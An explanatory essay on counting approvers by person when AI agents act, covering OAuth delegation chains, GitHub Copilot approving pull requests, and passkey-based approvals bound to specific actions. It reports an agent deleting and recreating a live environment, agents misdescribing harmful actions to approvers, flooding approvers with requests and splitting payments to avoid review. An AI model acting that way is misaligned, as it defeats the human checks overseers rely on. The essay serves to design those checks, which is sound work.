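Binding agents to people would not detect every Sybil attack that Reid and colleagues describe, because an attacker can also take over other people's agents, which would still trace back to separate, genuine principals. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for groups of identities that behave alike. This might work for fake product reviews, but in a company where most agents run on the same model and read the same instructions, honest reviewers could also look suspiciously similar.

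### Does a company need proof of personhood?

A company probably doesn't need a global system for its own staff. Douceur's result applies where there is no trusted authority, and an employer already has one in its personnel department. The company has interviewed Ana, checked her right to work and asked for her tax number, and it pays her every month. It only needs to know whether two accounts on a list of perhaps a dozen approvers belong to her, not whether she has another credential somewhere in the world.

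Reid and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that an organisation running all of its own agents can guarantee the identity system through good design, whereas on the open internet nobody may have the authority to issue identities. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue against central registration for agents, but their reasons also concern open systems, where people quickly copy and retire agents across platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar. They propose identifiers that each agent's key-holder can create without asking anyone. A company that relied on these identifiers would give up a useful advantage of central registration, which is that it can refuse to recognise any agent it has not registered.

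A central register also makes it easier to withdraw permission. Reid and colleagues note that decentralised systems have no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, so they use credentials that expire quickly. A company can check its own register each time someone approves. If the Ronin bridge had checked each time whether the DAO still allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it, and the DAO had kept that record up to date, the old permission would not have worked.

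The privacy that makes personhood credentials attractive on the internet is a drawback when approvers must be accountable. If two pseudonyms approve a deletion, the company can tell that two people took part but can't question either of them. It could attach names to the pseudonyms, but an employee register would identify the approvers without the extra cryptography.

The case for outside proof that approvers are different people is stronger when they don't share an employer. Two companies that jointly control a system may not trust each other's staff lists, and a volunteer project like XZ Utils has no staff list. With personhood credentials, Lasse Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, could have checked whether the accounts pressuring him belonged to different people, but not whether those people were working together. A government could have passed that check honestly by assigning a different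 employee to each account.

The rule may also fail to restrain the company's own leaders if they can decide who counts as an employee. Control over the list of approvers is a particular concern inside AI companies. Multichain had people operating its nodes and presumably knew who they were, but that did not help because the nodes ran under an account the chief executive owned.

### Who the employment records leave out

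A simple check is to look up the employee number behind every approving account, reject any account without one, and count accounts that share a number as one approver. This should catch Ana's second login, but the check depends on complete records, and records are often incomplete.

Contractors are the most obvious gap. An agency or the purchasing department may hold their details, and the company may know only that a supplier is providing four engineers. The supplier might let whoever is on shift use the same account. An employee who leaves and returns as a contractor can end up with two records and, if nobody closed the first account, can approve twice. Contracts also tend to be ended in one system and permissions in another, which is roughly what happened between Sky Mavis and the Axie DAO. A company could require contractors to pass the same identity check as staff before they approve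 anything, or keep them off the list of approvers.

Service accounts, which belong to programs, have no employment record. Organizations usually name an owner for each one, but the owner may be a team or someone who has left. Even an accurate entry shows only who is responsible for the account, because anyone with its password or key can use it. Snowflake's ban on approvals from service users deals with this, provided somebody has labelled the accounts correctly. But an administrator may set up an agent as an ordinary user, perhaps because the software requires it, and the agent's account then looks like a person's.

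Administrators are harder to deal with because they maintain the records that the check relies on. An administrator who can create users could add an invented employee, Clara, to the directory, give her an employee number and put her on the list of approvers. Comparing the directory with the payroll should expose Clara, since nobody pays her, but only if someone else makes the comparison and the administrator cannot also edit the payroll. The administrator could also change which employee an existing account belongs to, so that Ana's second login appears to be Ben's. The personnel department should therefore control the record of which employee each account belongs to, and the approval system should treat any change to that record as a change to the list of approvers.

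A small company could supplement the records with a version of Douceur's simultaneous test. If it has nine approvers, it can ask all nine to come to the same room at the same time, each with the device they use to approve. Checking them one at a time over several weeks would be more convenient, but someone with two identities could then appear twice.

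## How can approvals be counted by person when agents do the work?

A company can look up Ana's logins in its staff records, but her three agent sessions, agent-41, agent-42 and agent-43, each use their own token instead. The approval software can count them as one person only if it has a record connecting them to her. That record is the delegation chain, which links an agent's action, through any intermediate agents, to the person on whose authority the agent acts.

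### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates its user when it acts under the user's identity and the log shows only the user. If Ana's sessions had all impersonated her, the log would have shown her proposing the deletion and approving it twice, and an ordinary ban on self-approval would have stopped her. But with impersonation, the log can't show whether Ben read the script himself, because it also shows Ben when the agent that handles his queue approves a request.

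Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the log records both the agent and the person it acts for, as in "agent-42, acting for Ana". The software can then count all of Ana's sessions as one person and distinguish Ben's agent from Ben himself.

| How agents identify themselves | Log entry for Ana's second session | Can the software tell that her sessions share a person? | Can it tell Ben's agent from Ben? |
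|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity only | agent-42 | No | Yes |
| Impersonation | Ana | Yes | No |
| Delegation | agent-42, acting for Ana | Yes | Yes |

Impersonation is the easiest of these to set up because the agent can run in a browser or terminal where its user is already logged in. For delegation, a company has to give each agent its own identity and make sure every token also identifies a person.

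### Inside a delegation token

Many companies already have the basic tools for this in OAuth, a set of standards that lets one program get limited access to another on a user's behalf. The program presents a token that an authorisation server has issued and signed. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, defines how a program can trade one token for another, and covers both impersonation and delegation.

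Suppose Ana logs in and receives a token that names her. Agent-41 has a token that names the agent. The agent sends both to the company's authorisation server, hers as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". The server checks that both are genuine and that its policy lets agent-41 act for Ana. It then issues a new token, which would contain these two entries among others:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
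  "act": { "sub": "agent-41" }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, is the person the work is for. The "act" entry names the actor, the party now doing the work. Because the server signs the token, agent-41 can't replace Ana's name with Ben's. If the server had left out the "act" entry, the token would have been an impersonation token, and the database could not have detected that an agent was involved.

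Now suppose agent-41 starts another agent, agent-44, to test the deletion script on a copy of the backups. Agent-44 needs its own token, so it goes through the same exchange, using agent-41's token as the subject token. The result has one "act" entry inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-44",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-41" }
  }
}
```

The outer entry is the current actor and the inner one is the agent that came before it. Ana stays at the top no matter how many agents join the chain, so a system can find out whose authority agent-44 is using by reading one field.

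The chain's length is not a reliable count of the people or agents involved, because an agent's name can appear twice if it exchanges its token twice, perhaps to narrow its permissions before calling another service.

The standard also says that a system deciding whether to allow something may consider only the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. This isn't a problem in Ana's case, since her name is at the top. But if agent-41 passes the job to an agent that Ana's colleague Eva set up, and Eva's agent passes it on again, Eva's agent becomes an earlier actor. Software that follows the standard would then ignore it when deciding who may approve. Even if the software did read the entry, it would find only the agent's name and would have to look up who was behind it.

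A token also shows whose authority an agent has, but the agent may be following someone else's instructions. If Ben types into Ana's session, the token still names only Ana. A company that wants to know everyone who directed the work needs the session history as well.

### Where the standards stand

As of October 2026, several proposals aim to fill these gaps, but there is no agreed standard. Most of the recent work on agents consists of drafts submitted for discussion to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards.

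McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that the existing specifications have useful parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to state what type of entity an actor is. The lack of a stated type matters for counting people, because only someone who knows how the company chooses names would recognise "agent-41" as an agent, and an agent called "ben.carter" would look like an employee.

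A group from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and other companies is working on longer chains. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six "profiles", or sets of rules, for recording and checking a delegation path across successive exchanges. Some disclose the full chain, while others disclose part of it or only the current actor. A company has good reasons to hide part of a chain from an outside supplier, but it would want the full chain when counting approvers, because the hidden part might include someone who directed the work. An April draft on the same subject, on the IETF website (2026), also sets out when software may rely on the record of earlier actors instead of treating it as information only.

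The April drafts expire on 27 October and 1 November 2026, and the June draft by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December, unless someone renews or replaces them. The IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

A single company can manage without a finished standard, because it decides what goes into its tokens and can keep a central register of its agents. The lack of a standard is a bigger problem when an agent from one company asks for approval in another company's system, which has to interpret a chain it did not create.

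### The counting rule

Once the company can trace sessions to people, it can state the approval rule in terms of people. Let D be the set of people who directed, launched or configured the work that led to the request. Let P be the set of people who approved it. The action may go ahead only if

|P \ D| ≥ k,

where P \ D means everyone in P who is not also in D, and the vertical bars mean the number of people in that set. With k = 1 this is the ordinary two-person rule, with one person behind the request and another who approves it. Ana's company requires two approvals besides the proposer's, so it has k = 2.

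Suppose Ana tries again. Agent-41 proposes the deletion, agent-42 and agent-43 approve it, and this time Ben reads the script and approves it too. The log shows three approvals from three identities, none of which proposed the deletion. Counted by session, that is one more than the company requires. Counted by person, and treating an agent's approval as its owner's for now,

D = {Ana}
P = {Ana, Ben}
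P \ D = {Ben}
|P \ D| = 1 < 2.

The action fails. Ana could open forty more sessions and get forty more approvals without changing the result, because a set contains each person only once and the rule removes Ana anyway. She needs a second colleague to approve the action. If Eva also reads the script and approves it, P \ D becomes {Ben, Eva} and the action passes.

D must be complete, because anyone the company leaves out can approve their own work. Wrongly adding someone is less serious, since Ana only has to find another approver. So when the software can't trace a session to anyone, it should refuse the request. Treating D as empty would let whoever secretly directed the session count as an independent approver.

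However, "configured" can't cover everyone who ever changed the agent's settings. Suppose Priya, an engineer on the team that runs the agents, wrote instructions that every agent in the company reads. Taken literally, the rule would put her in D for every request, so she could never approve anything. One reasonable limit is to leave her out of D if enough independent people approved her instructions before the agents began using them, because then no request would depend on instructions that she alone had chosen. If she changed the instructions this morning and nobody has checked them, she belongs in D.

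### Users, programs and people

Computer scientists studied separation of duties long before AI agents existed. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses care less about secrecy than about preventing fraud and error. In their model, a user can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Their most basic rule for separating duties bars anyone who creates or certifies one of these programs from running it on live data.

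An agent could fit into this model as a user or as a program. If the company treats agent-41, agent-42 and agent-43 as users, Ana can divide the duties among them. If it treats them as programs that Ana runs, she is the only user, which matches the counting rule. Treating them as programs fits the model's purpose better, but Clark and Wilson required someone to certify that each program always leaves the data in a valid state. Nobody can certify that for an agent that writes new commands each time it runs. The model therefore gives a good reason to trace the sessions to Ana, but very little assurance about what the sessions will do.

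*On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) gives a more exact definition. If a task needs permissions p₁ to pₙ, the policy is that no group of fewer than k users may together hold all n of them. The paper distinguishes this aim from the role restrictions companies use to achieve it, such as a ban on anyone being both a proposer and an approver.

Ana's company could satisfy the restriction and, apparently, the aim if each of her sessions held one of three permissions: to propose, to give the first approval or to give the second. No session would have two roles, and no two sessions would hold all three permissions, so the policy would be met for k = 3 if sessions were the users. It would not be met if people were the users, because Ana alone would hold all three permissions. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but it does not determine who counts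 as a user.

Li and colleagues also showed that checking their policy directly is hard in general (coNP-complete), because it means searching all the possible groups of users for one that is too small and still holds every permission. The counting rule avoids this search because it covers only the people who took part in one request, and comparing two short lists is easy. However, a check of everyone's permissions can warn a company that Ana has collected enough access to act alone before she tries to, whereas the counting rule applies only once she makes a request.

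### Whose approval is an agent's approval?

The Ana example has the same result whether the company counts an agent's approval as its owner's or as nobody's. In the first case Ana is in P, but the rule removes her because she is also in D, and in the second she is never in P.

The choice matters when the agent belongs to someone outside D. Suppose Eva reads Ana's script and approves it, and Ben's agent approves it during his meeting. If an agent's approval counts as its owner's, P \ D is {Ben, Eva} and the script deletes the backups. If it counts as nobody's, P \ D is {Eva} and the request waits for Ben.

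The company can reasonably accept weaker evidence that Ana was involved than that Ben agreed. Putting Ana in D makes the action harder to carry out, so a mistake there causes some delay, whereas putting Ben in P makes the action easier, and doing so by mistake removes the safeguard. The company can therefore hold Ana responsible for everything her agents propose without letting Ben's agent agree for him, even though Ben chose the agent, gave it his instructions and answers for what it does.

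Ben may also have set up the agent in March, before the script existed. And if Ana can send it messages, she can try to talk it into approving. If she succeeds, the company will record her decision under Ben's name. A company that counts an agent's approval as its owner's should at least discard the approval when anyone in D has directed or configured that agent.

For an irreversible action, the safer default is to count only people's approvals. The company can still use agents' reviews by letting an agent's objection hold up the request until a person has read the objection, since an objection can be useful even if it doesn't come from an independent person. This default depends on the software being able to tell a person's approval from an agent's, which requires proof that a human pressed the button.

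### What GitHub does with Copilot's work

GitHub, a website where developers store and work on code, already applies part of the counting rule. A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", which colleagues can review, and a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges the change into the main version. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests.

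Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, has a "cloud agent" that writes changes on request. If the rule excluded only the author's approval, Ana could ask Copilot for a change and approve it herself, since Copilot would be the author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve. Under the counting rule, GitHub puts the requester in D.

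GitHub can do this because it records delegation in the code's history. According to its guide to the agent's risks, Copilot signs each change as its author, the developer who asked for it appears as co-author, and the entry links to the agent's session log. The agent is also limited to adding code to one branch, a separate working copy, and cannot approve or merge a pull request.

Repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved, even when approvals are required. An agent that uses an administrator's login may be able to do the same.

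### Shared, edited and scheduled work

According to GitHub, anyone who can change a project's code can direct Copilot on an existing pull request by mentioning Copilot in a comment. Suppose Ana asks for a pull request and Ben then comments with further instructions. Both have now directed Copilot, so D = {Ana, Ben}, and the co-author entries should record both of them. But GitHub's guidance refers to the person who asked for the pull request, and leaves unclear whether Ben could still give a required approval. Under the counting rule he couldn't, and with k = 2 Ana would have to find two more people to approve the pull request.

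This is a drawback in a small team. If four of five engineers have given the agent instructions, only one is left to approve, and no request can pass with k = 2. People would soon learn to keep their names out of D, for example by telling Ana what to type. A single OAuth token doesn't help catch this, since its "sub" field identifies only one person.

Ben shouldn't count, even though he and Ana are two people. If he has read the whole change and agrees with it, counting him would still mean that neither of them could act alone, but the part he asked for wouldn't get a fresh look. Being in D also doesn't show that he agrees with the change. He may have asked Copilot to correct a spelling mistake and never noticed the deletion.

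The same problem comes up when a reviewer edits the change. Say Ben is reviewing Ana's script, finds that it deletes the wrong folder and fixes it himself by changing one word. A good reviewer should do this, but under the rule with k = 1, neither he nor Ana can now approve the result, so they need a third person.

A gentler version applies the rule to each edit separately. Let Dₑ be the people who directed edit e, and let P contain only people who approved the final version. The change passes if

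|P \ Dₑ| ≥ k for every edit e.

If Ana and Ben both approve the final script, then P = {Ana, Ben}. For Ana's original text, P \ Dₑ = {Ben}, and for Ben's correction it is {Ana}. Each set contains one person, so the change passes with k = 1. Neither of them could have changed the script alone, because each needed the other's approval.

The separate count works only when the company can tell whose edit is whose. If Ana and Ben both instructed the same session and it combined their instructions into one script, the company has to treat both as directors of the whole script. The approvals must also come after the last edit. GitHub can cancel existing approvals when someone adds new code, if the project has turned that setting on. GitHub's guidance lets a reviewer either edit Copilot's branch directly or ask Copilot to make the correction. A rule that excluded only the account that last added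 code would not exclude a reviewer who asked Copilot for the correction, because that account would be Copilot's.

A scheduled agent may act when nobody is directing it. GitHub has "automations", which run Copilot at set times or in response to events, and it attributes their work to whoever created the automation. That person can't approve that work. This seems right but incomplete, because D should also include anyone who has since changed the automation's instructions without independent approval.

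This is harder to apply when an event starts the agent. Suppose Ana creates an automation that tries to fix every bug that colleagues report. Ben files a report describing the change he wants, the automation writes it, and GitHub attributes the pull request to Ana. If Ben can approve it, he has in effect approved his own request without Ana's involvement. GitHub's guide bars the automation's creator from approving but doesn't mention the person whose report triggered it. By default, GitHub ignores events from people who lack permission to change the code, but Ben has that permission. Under the counting rule, Ben launched the work, so he is in D along with Ana.

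If Ana leaves the company, her automation may go on making requests. Those requests would still need approval from k other people, but nobody would be left to explain what the automation was for or to notice if someone else started giving it instructions. The company should suspend the automation when it closes Ana's account, and restart it only after someone has taken responsibility for it.

### When Copilot's own approval counts

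Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests as well as write them, in a public preview introduced by GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is off by default, and administrators can switch it on for a whole company or a single project. Copilot's approval then satisfies the project's approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's guide to using code review.

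It's unclear from GitHub's two current guides to Copilot code review whether Copilot's approval counts for changes that Copilot itself wrote, though neither guide includes an exception for them. Copilot's cloud agent cannot approve pull requests, but that limit doesn't settle the question, because the reviewer is a separate part of Copilot and appears under its own account name. GitHub has confirmed that the reviewer can now give the cloud agent's pull requests a full review. Copilot can therefore probably approve its own work, but a company that cares about the answer should try it on a test project.

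If it can, the number of people needed goes down by one:

| Approvals the project requires | People needed if only people can approve | People needed if Copilot supplies one approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

Ana is the only person left in the first row. She asks for the change, Copilot writes and approves it, and she merges it. GitHub's guide to the agent's risks says a human must review and merge the cloud agent's drafts, but that page predates the new option, and Ana could meet that requirement herself. The number of independent people who approved, |P \ D|, is zero.

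The same table applies if Ana writes the code herself, a case GitHub's option plainly covers. A project that requires one approval and accepts it from Copilot no longer has a two-person rule, whoever wrote the change. The unanswered question affects whether the same company's AI may both write and check the code with only Ana involved. Whether an AI review could be a good substitute for a person's is a separate matter from how many people took part.

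Ana may also be able to influence the reviewer. A project can contain written instructions for Copilot's reviews, and GitHub says Copilot reads them from the branch with the proposed changes instead of the main version, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. This also lets Ana change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request she wants it to approve. GitHub doesn't say how Copilot would respond to an instruction to approve everything, and it might well ignore one, but a reviewer that takes instructions from someone in D is hardly independent of D.

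The best available protection seems to be for administrators to limit which files Copilot's approval can apply to. They should exclude the several kinds of files that contain instructions for Copilot. They may also want to exclude files that list the outside software a project depends on, such as package.json, because Copilot's reviewer doesn't read them and an attacker could add a malicious dependency there. GitHub's guides don't cover what an approval means when a pull request includes a file the reviewer skipped.

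Copilot can also fix the problems it finds. If a developer clicks "Fix with Copilot" on a review comment, the agent can add its correction to the same pull request. The new code cancels Copilot's earlier approval, but the developer can ask Copilot for another. Ana could repeat this several times without anyone else seeing the change. GitHub advises people to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

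### SLSA's two-party review

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework of security levels that software projects can use to show how well they protect their code from tampering. Its "source track" covers changes to the code. At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires "two trusted persons to review all changes to protected branches". The stated aim is to prevent anyone from changing the software alone.

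The wording refers to people, whereas many approval rules refer to accounts. SLSA's definition of a review is broader, since an "actor" can approve a change by logging in to a review tool. An agent with a login might be an actor, but it is not a person in any ordinary sense. So an AI's approval may qualify as a review without counting toward Level 4.

A project that requires one approval and lets Copilot give it would therefore fall short of Level 4, since Ana is the only person involved. If the project turned off Copilot's approvals and Ben approved the change, two people would have taken part, which is enough to prevent unilateral changes. But Level 4 literally requires two people to review the change, and Ana is one of them only if checking the work she asked for counts as reviewing it. If it does, Level 4 corresponds to k = 1; otherwise it corresponds to k = 2, and Eva would also have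 to approve.

### Kiro and its operator's permissions

An incident at Amazon shows how a company can lose the second person's check even without false approvers. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to examine their spending had a disruption in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing employees, that the disruption lasted 13 hours. The employees said it began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming agent, make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. They also said the company treated Kiro as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require one.

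Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It attributed the disruption to user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which it called a user access control problem. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or a manual change. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

These accounts conflict less than the argument about blame suggests, because if an agent has its operator's permissions, it also has any mistakes in them. The two sides disagree about whether an engineer making the same change by hand would have needed a colleague's approval. The employees' account suggests that approval would have been needed, and that Amazon therefore lost a safeguard by letting Kiro do the work. Amazon's statement suggests that the gap was already there and would have let an engineer make the change alone.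 Neither side has published the access settings that would settle the question.

The counting rule gives the same result either way. By default, Kiro requests authorisation from the engineer running it, who is in D. However many times that engineer approves, |P \ D| stays at zero, so with k = 1 the change would have had to wait for a colleague's approval. Nobody can say whether the colleague would have spotted the problem. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is roughly the rule with k = 1, as long as the peer is a person and reviews the change as well as the access request.

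## How can a system tell that a person gave the approval, and to what?

A rule that counts only people's approvals requires a way to recognise them, but most approval systems collect rather weak evidence that a person approved. When Ben logs in to the company's approval website, the server gives his browser a token. The browser attaches it to every later request so that Ben doesn't have to type his password on each page. Clicking "approve" sends another such request. The request looks the same if an agent controlling the browser clicks the button, or if a program copies the token and sends the request without opening the page. The request therefore shows only that something with access to Ben's session sent it.

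A "yes" in the agent's own chat is even weaker evidence of approval. The agent writes the question, and anyone who can post there, possibly including the agent, can answer it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites an example from a two-week test of agents by Shapira and colleagues. Someone who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to carry out a destructive reset. The agent asked for confirmation twice, and the same person confirmed both times in the same conversation.

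A system that receives approvals through a separate application may also be unable to tell whether a person gave them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a workflow that pauses until a reviewer approves the agent's next step. The reviewer decides in an application, which holds the necessary credentials and sends the answer on the reviewer's behalf. The workflow can't check whether a reviewer was involved, so it has to trust the application. AWS advises companies to log the reviewer's identity, but that entry comes from the same application.

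Kodathala and colleagues propose a two-part test. Someone who takes control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A one-time code sent to Ben's phone can pass the first part if the agent can't read his messages. It fails the second because the code contains nothing about the action, so whoever obtains it can use it to approve a different action.

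### How a passkey approval works

A passkey can satisfy the first part of the test. It is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key checks them. The device that holds the private key, such as Ben's phone or a small USB security key, is called an authenticator. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard known as WebAuthn, sets out how websites use these keys.

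Ben first registers his phone. The company's server sends the phone a random number, called a challenge, and an identifier for Ben's account. Ben scans his fingerprint, and the phone creates a new pair of keys for this website. The phone keeps the private key and sends the public key to the server, which stores it in Ben's account.

When Ben needs to approve something, the server sends a new challenge. His browser adds the address of the website he is on, and once he responds to the prompt, his phone signs the two together. The server checks the signature against the stored public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own. An agent that recorded yesterday's signature can't reuse it, because the challenge has changed, and a signature Ben gave on an imitation website would contain the wrong address. The private key never reaches the browser,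 so an agent that controls the browser can only request a signature.

Ben can respond to the prompt in two ways. A test of user presence usually requires only a touch, which anyone can give, so it shows only that somebody was at the device. User verification requires something that distinguishes one user from another, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. The device does this check itself, and the server receives a signed statement that it succeeded.

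Companies that want verification have to require it. The sample code in the standard marks it as "preferred", which still lets a device without a PIN or fingerprint reader respond with a touch. For an approval that counts towards a two-person rule, the server should reject any signature without verification. The standard also warns websites not to rely on verification the first time a passkey reports it. Suppose Ben has only ever touched his security key and leaves it on his desk. Ana might be able to set a PIN on it, and the server would then receive a signature marked as coming from a verified user.

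### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that something holding Ben's private key answered this challenge. It shows that Ben decided only if several other things are also true.

The authenticator has to be one that needs a human. The standard permits software-only authenticators, which a program can cause to sign without anyone touching anything. Kodathala and colleagues used one in their experiments to stand in for the approver's phone. A company can guard against this through attestation, in which the authenticator supplies evidence of its make and type when someone registers it, so the company can accept only models it trusts. The company may also want to refuse passkeys that a user can copy to other devices, since one of those devices could be the laptop where Ben's agent runs. The server can recognise these passkeys because the standard requires a marker on every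 passkey that a user can back up. In one of the standard's examples, an employer avoids both problems by posting each employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sending a temporary PIN by another route.

Ben also has to be the person using the device. User verification separates the people who can unlock the device from everyone else, but according to the standard, it doesn't give the server "a concrete identification of the user". If Ana and Ben both know the PIN, or have both stored a fingerprint on the same phone, WebAuthn treats them as one user. A security key is harder to share casually than a password, because Ben has to hand it over and can't use it in the meantime. But a busy manager may well leave a key and PIN with an assistant.

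WebAuthn can't show how many people gave approval either. If Ana registers two security keys to two accounts, both keys produce valid signatures, and the company still needs its staff records to tell that both keys are hers.

Ben can touch his own phone without agreeing to the request. W3C defines user consent as agreeing with what one is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. The phone can't measure whether Ben has done this. In an ordinary passkey login, it doesn't display the challenge, which is a number that would mean nothing to him, so he relies on whatever the web page shows.

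### Binding the approval to the action

Banks faced a version of this problem with online payments. After a customer approved a payment to their landlord, malicious software could change the account number before the bank received it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking", which means that the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The bank may accept each code only once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen and limit the risk from phones and computers that the payer uses for other things.

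An amount and a payee describe a single payment quite well. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total and the list of payees. Read literally, that rule would let someone move money between payees in the same batch without invalidating the code. An approval for Ana's deletion has to cover every detail, because changing one word can delete a different folder.

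Effect binding extends dynamic linking to other kinds of action. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, called ASU (Agent Step-Up), most of the work falls to a gateway. This is a program on a separate computer, outside the agent's control, that holds the credentials needed to carry out the action. Ana's deletion would go through it like this:

1. Agent-41 asks the gateway to delete the backups. The gateway rewrites the request in one standard form, called a canonical description. It writes file locations out in full and refuses any setting it doesn't recognise.
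2. The gateway computes a digest of the description, a 256-bit number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptions with the same one.
3. The gateway combines the digest with an identifier for this request and a random number to make the WebAuthn challenge.
4. Ben opens the approval page on his phone. The page comes straight from the gateway, which builds it from the canonical description. Anything the agent wrote to explain the request appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
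5. Ben gives his fingerprint, and the phone signs the challenge.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the description it stored at the start. If the agent sends a changed version, the gateway refuses to run it. An approval that nobody uses in time expires.

Let Δ be the description, H the function that computes digests, id the request's identifier and n the random number. Leaving out some minor fields, the gateway calculates

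h = H(Δ)
c = H(h, id, n)

and Ben's phone signs c. If agent-41 changes the folder after Ben has approved, the new description has a different h and so a different c, and Ben's signature doesn't match it.

ASU requires only one person to approve each action. To satisfy a rule that requires two independent people, Ben and Eva could each sign a separate challenge containing the same h. The approvers would then be the people who signed h, and approval of an earlier draft would not count towards the final script.

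The description also has to include everything that determines the result. If it contains only "run cleanup.sh", Ana can change what is in cleanup.sh after Ben has signed, and the digest will stay the same. Adding a digest of the script's contents would prevent that. "Delete all backups older than 90 days" will cover another day's backups by tomorrow, so it would be safer to list the backups by name.

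### What happened when researchers tested it

Many agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine runtimes and studied the code of a tenth. For eight of the ten, they could measure whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one partly passed, and in the other four, someone could change the action after approval, for example when the paused agent resumed.

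Researchers audited ten agent runtimes and were able to test seven of them for flooding, where an agent makes many approval requests. None of the seven limited the number of requests, and in five an agent made 20 in a single turn. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the ten runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could check. Developers can add the missing protections themselves. The audit leaves out some widely used programming agents, including Claude Code and Cursor.

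The researchers then attacked ASU and several simpler designs, using programs in place of both the agent and the approver. If an approval covered a whole session, the agent could always substitute another action or use the approval twice. Neither attack worked against ASU. The researchers expected this because it follows almost directly from the design, which also makes it the result a company can rely on most.

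They also used Tamarin, a tool for checking proofs about security protocols, to show that the action that runs is always one the approver agreed to. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the page and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person holding the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page shows the same action that it asks the device to sign.

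When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack.

Binding an approval to an action doesn't help if the approver misunderstood the action. To measure how much the display matters, the researchers replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which hidden instructions try to divert an agent from its task. The agent described each harmful action as the one its user had asked for. In a separate test, 15 language models from nine vendors acted as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones.

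| Result | With the agent's description | With ASU's trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against a simulated approver who compares everything with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that succeeded against a simulated approver who believes the agent | 54% | 54% |
| Harmful requests that the language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the language models refused | 0% | 16% |

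The 3% is a best case because that simulated approver checks more thoroughly than any person would. The trusted display did not help the approver who believes the agent while the agent's explanation was still on the page. Removing the explanation cut successful attacks from 54% to 5%. The language models did about equally well with and without the explanation, so the risk may depend on the approver. A cautious company could still hide the explanation until the approver has looked at the action.

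One of the harmful requests explains the models' improvement. The agent asked to email a report to the user's boss, as the user had instructed, and to send a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused when the display listed both recipients. A person relying on the agent's description would have been just as unlikely to notice the copy.

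The refusals of harmless requests came mostly from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of a real message, and the trusted display showed it, so the models refused because the agent was sending a placeholder. Without those cases, the models would have refused about 2% of harmless requests. Approvers at a real company could also refuse harmless requests if the display includes details they don't expect or understand.

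### Repeated requests and small steps

Effect binding helps much less against an agent that floods the approver with requests. With no limit on requests, flooding succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks things. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under ASU's limits, which allow one pending request per session and lock the requester out after three refusals.

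The arithmetic is discouraging even with a fairly careful approver. Suppose Ben wrongly approves one harmful request in five, an error rate the study assumed for one kind of altered email address. An agent that gets three attempts then succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

If Eva also has to approve, and she makes mistakes as often as Ben but independently of him, each attempt has a 1 in 25 chance of passing both. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then about 12%. The lockout should apply to Ana across all her sessions. Otherwise, she could open a new session after every third refusal.

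An agent may also avoid asking at all. In one test, an agent tried to move $500 in payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This always worked when the gateway checked each payment separately, and never when it also limited the total. The European rules similarly let banks skip the full check for remote payments of up to €30, but only while the customer's payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Ana's company would need a similar limit on deletions, or her agent could remove the backups one at a time.

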